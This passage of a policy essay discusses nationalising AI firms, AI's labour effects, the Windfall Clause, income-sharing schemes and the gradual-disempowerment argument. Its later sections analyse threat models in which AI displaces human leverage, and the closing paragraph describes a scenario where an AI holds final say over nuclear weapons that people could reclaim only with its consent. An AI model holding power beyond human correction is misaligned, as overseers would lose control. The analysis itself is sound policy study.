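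American precedents show that it matters whether Congress has authorized a takeover. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. With Congress's backing, the government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until March 1920, paid the owners rent, and then returned the lines. A temporary takeover like this would suit an AI emergency better than permanent ownership, though officials might be reluctant to hand back something that made them so much more powerful.

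Bostrom's objection to a national project also applies here, since 95.8 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and would own no part of it. He also thinks property rights, which courts and investors already defend, may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AI. His argument is weaker for a company whose other shareholders can't outvote its seven founders.

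A government that owns AI developers also has to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because of that conflict. A state-owned AI developer would need a regulator that the president couldn't easily overrule.

The main problem with nationalisation is that a government may want to race even more than a company does. Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this gives no weight to a foreign rival's losses, so nationalisation would end the race between American companies but leave the race with China unchanged or make it worse. A president who wanted to slow down could do so without buying any companies, since a licensing law would bind every developer in the country without giving the government a share price to protect.

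## Spreading the gains and keeping people's influence

A government can share out what AI companies earn without buying them, by taxing them, owning some of their shares, or holding them to a promise to give money away. These measures become urgent if people can no longer earn a good living by working, and so far the evidence on that is mixed.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

In June 2026 the latest American unemployment rate was 4.3 percent, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026), so AI had not caused mass unemployment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found no widespread displacement either, but they reported in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. That figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that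 19 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared. The gap would be the same size if employment fell 9 percent in exposed jobs and rose 12 percent in others.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1 percent. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much. Other research found that companies that spend more on AI also hire more. But according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard replied that growing companies may spend more on everything.

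The Stanford and Danish findings can both be right. A company that stops hiring beginners but keeps its existing staff reduces employment among young people without changing the pay or hours of people who already have jobs.

### The Windfall Clause

Developers could promise now to share profits that they may never make. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits, which companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of world output. With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, their illustrative brackets work out as follows:

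| Profits as a share of world output | In today's money | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| **0.1% to 1%** | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| **1% to 10%** | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| **Above 10%** | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would owe nothing. Even a company with a yearly profit of $100 billion, which very few companies have ever made, would owe nothing. At $1 trillion it would owe $8.8 billion, or about a dollar for each person in the world. A company with a profit of $5 trillion would owe, in trillions of dollars:

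0.01 × (1.2 − 0.12) + 0.20 × (5 − 1.2) = 0.771

That is $771 billion, about 15 percent of its profit, or $93 per person.

The brackets apply to each company separately, so the clause raises much less if several companies share the market. Ten companies that each earned $500 billion would owe $38 billion in total, about a twentieth of the $771 billion that a single company earning $5 trillion would owe. The thresholds also rise with the world economy, so if AI doubled world output, that single company would owe $542 billion.

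The expected cost of the promise is low when a company signs it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion windfall by 2060 would take on an expected cost of about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American courts would allow companies to sign, because judges assess a decision by what directors could expect when they made it.

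The clause may also reduce the pressure to race, since a developer loses less if a rival wins and has to share the proceeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) found that companies in its model rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after they learn one another's capabilities. Real companies may be more willing to back out. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and committed anything above that to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

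O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, and that a company could use loopholes in the clause or refuse to pay. But the clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and it can send money to people in countries that have no AI company to tax.

### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) matches policies to the American unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, the government would give people investment accounts, insure their wages and pay for training. At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. At this point, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as the rules applied to every company.

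If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government might need to provide permanent support, such as a basic income or a public wealth fund. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for this case. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and promises to pay its fair share, but doesn't suggest a rate.

OpenAI has been similarly vague. In April it proposed a national fund paid for partly by AI companies, and a shift from payroll taxes to taxes on capital gains (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). Fortune noted that OpenAI didn't specify a corporate tax rate either, and quoted the policy researcher Anton Leicht calling the plan "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

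The unemployment rate may also be a poor trigger, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 95 of every 100 people in the labour force have jobs and five are looking. If six workers lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, the number with jobs falls to 89, but the unemployment rate rises only from 5 to 5.3 percent. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching wages, participation in the labour force and workers' share of national income.

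### Four ways to share the income

A **public wealth fund** owns shares on behalf of citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and the payment was $1,000 in 2025. An AI fund would pay much less at first. If Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the US government 5 percent of their shares, as Altman has suggested, the fund would hold about $145 billion. Paying out 4 percent of that each year would give every American $17. If both companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would be $170.

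**Capital accounts** give each person an investment fund. The US government has begun putting $1,000 into such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, add shares in AI companies, and let people withdraw money to retrain or move. At 6 percent annual growth, $1,000 becomes about $2,850 in 18 years but only about $1,190 in three. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't replace wages lost soon.

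**Wage insurance** replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If a worker's pay drops from $60,000 to $40,000 and the insurance covers half of the loss, she receives $10,000 a year for a limited period. Someone who can't find any job receives nothing from it. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance brought people back to work quickly enough to pay for itself, but says Canadian and German results were less encouraging.

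A **cash dividend** reaches everyone, so it costs far more. Paying $1,000 a month to America's 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly 60 percent of federal revenue. A 25 percent tax on $1 trillion of AI profits would fund about $930 a year for each adult.

| | Who pays | When people receive money | If AI profits move abroad | If AI profits fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public wealth fund** | Companies that give shares, or taxpayers who buy them | Every year, once the fund earns enough | The fund keeps its share | Payments shrink, less so if the fund owns other assets |
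| **Capital accounts** | Government and donors | At a set age, or for retraining | Owners keep their shares | Accounts lose value |
| **Wage insurance** | Government | After taking a lower-paid job | Other taxes have to cover it | Other taxes have to cover it |
| **Cash dividend** | Companies or taxpayers | Regularly, whether or not they work | Payments fall unless the tax follows sales | Payments fall or the government borrows |

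The kind of tax matters as much as the rate. Suppose a company makes $100 billion in profit on $200 billion of American sales. A 25 percent profits tax raises $25 billion, but only $5 billion if the company reports $80 billion of the profit in another country. A 12.5 percent tax on sales raises $25 billion wherever the company reports its profit. But with the same sales, the company would owe $25 billion even in a year when it made no profit, and it would probably raise its prices.

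Governments also have to replace the taxes that workers pay now. Suppose an economy has an output of 100. Workers earn 60 and pay 25 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15 percent, so the government collects 21. If AI raises output to 110 but workers' share drops to 40 percent, the same tax rates bring in only 20.9, even though the country is richer and more people need help.

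### Plan A's citizen's dividend

The most generous proposal is the citizen's dividend in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreed slowdown. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* instead gives $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035, and says that fees for permits to use chips and robots fund the dividend, which goes to all American adults.

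The first payment alone would cost $6.75 trillion, more than the federal government now collects in all taxes. The scenario assumes that the economy can afford this because AI makes it grow by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages each year. In 2035 growth reaches about 100 percent, and AI does about 85 percent of the work, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. The most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has output 32 percent higher by 2030, an increase that an economy doubling every year would reach in under five months.

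Economic growth accounts for only part of the rise to $1.6 million. If output doubled each year for two years, it would grow fourfold, and a dividend that kept pace would reach $100,000 in 2035. The scenario's dividend grows 64-fold. It is tied to the supply of compute, which grows much faster than the rest of the economy, and its dollars are adjusted for an extreme fall in prices. The $1.6 million therefore shouldn't be read as what a household could spend on houses or haircuts at today's prices.

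The fees also depend on the agreement with China, because permits are valuable only while governments limit their number. If the agreement collapsed, people could lose their income just as the race resumed.

Plan A would give other countries a share of the wealth, but American voters would have little reason to defend it. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system. Getting the money to people would also be difficult, since only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites.

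### Gradual disempowerment

A generous dividend would still leave people dependent on whoever pays it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without an AI revolt, because governments and companies would no longer need them. Voting and spending give people some influence. They have further influence because companies need staff to produce anything, and governments need citizens' cooperation to collect taxes, fight wars and run offices.

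The process could begin with ordinary business decisions, such as a company replacing staff with AI because it is cheaper, then managers because it decides faster. Rivals would have to do the same or lose customers. As wages shrank, companies would earn more of their money from other automated companies and less from households, so what ordinary people want to buy would matter less to them.

Governments would also have less reason to serve the public. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, which gives officials a reason to want people healthy, educated and employed. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, officials would have more reason to please those companies. AI could also replace the soldiers and workers who can now refuse orders. In August 1980, striking Polish workers forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union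 because the economy couldn't run without them. If the shipyards and mines had been automated, the government could have waited for the strikers to give up.

Kulveit and colleagues add culture to this account. If AI writes most of the news and entertainment and provides much of people's companionship, it also shapes what people think they should demand. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because rich companies pay for lobbying and persuasion, and the resulting laws let them automate more. People might not notice they had lost influence until they tried to change something and couldn't.

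### Would people really lose their influence?

Politicians rarely dare to cut pensions even though retired people do no paid work, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But in no known democracy has almost everyone lived on payments from the state. Retired people today live among workers who expect pensions of their own, and the officials who count the votes are human.

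Oil states are the closest comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. If AI wealth works the same way, protections that exist before the money arrives have the best chance of lasting. However, oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

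Another objection is that if AI does what people want, they could ask it to protect their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI can serve each user faithfully and still produce a result that nobody wants. One company's AI might warn its owner that automating every job will weaken democracy. The owner could agree and automate anyway because, as in the two-company race, stopping alone would only let a competitor take the market.

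The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give people longer to respond. It wouldn't remove the incentive to replace them.

### Keeping decisions with people

Some ways of sharing income also share power. Epoch AI argues that people have more control if they own capital, through a public fund or individually, than if they receive a basic income. A fund may have more influence than millions of tiny shareholdings because it can vote as a large shareholder, although whoever runs the fund holds that power. Epoch AI also describes an extreme version in which each citizen owns valuable equipment fitted with a kill switch. Citizens could switch off their machines in protest, much as workers now strike. But a government could try to seize the switches, and citizens who panicked could switch off machines that a hospital depends on.

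*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by economists at Google DeepMind, assesses 11 policies by their effect on people's welfare, agency and democratic power.

Other proposals would limit what the state can do with AI. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and make their use abroad accountable to courts and legislatures, possibly by giving judges an off switch. He would stop the government from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy law. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would also have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

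Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people still have, tax AI income progressively, and require human oversight of important decisions. They also suggest giving people AI systems that represent their interests. Oversight can easily become a formality. An official who must approve 2,000 AI decisions on benefit claims in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. She would do better to check a random sample of 50, which would give her almost ten minutes for each. If the AI got 5 percent of the claims wrong, she would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. She would also need the authority to stop the system, and her office would need enough trained staff to work without it.

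Such rules slow down whoever adopts them. Like a safety pause, they may therefore last only if they also apply to rivals. For rules on weapons, those rivals include other countries.

Even Plan A eventually hands some decisions to AI. In its scenario, governments become confident around 2040 that their AI is fully aligned and give it the final say over nuclear weapons and other ultimate powers of the state, while people continue to run everyday policy. This would stop a president from launching missiles during a coup. But people could take those powers back only if the AI agreed, so a mistake about its alignment could be permanent.
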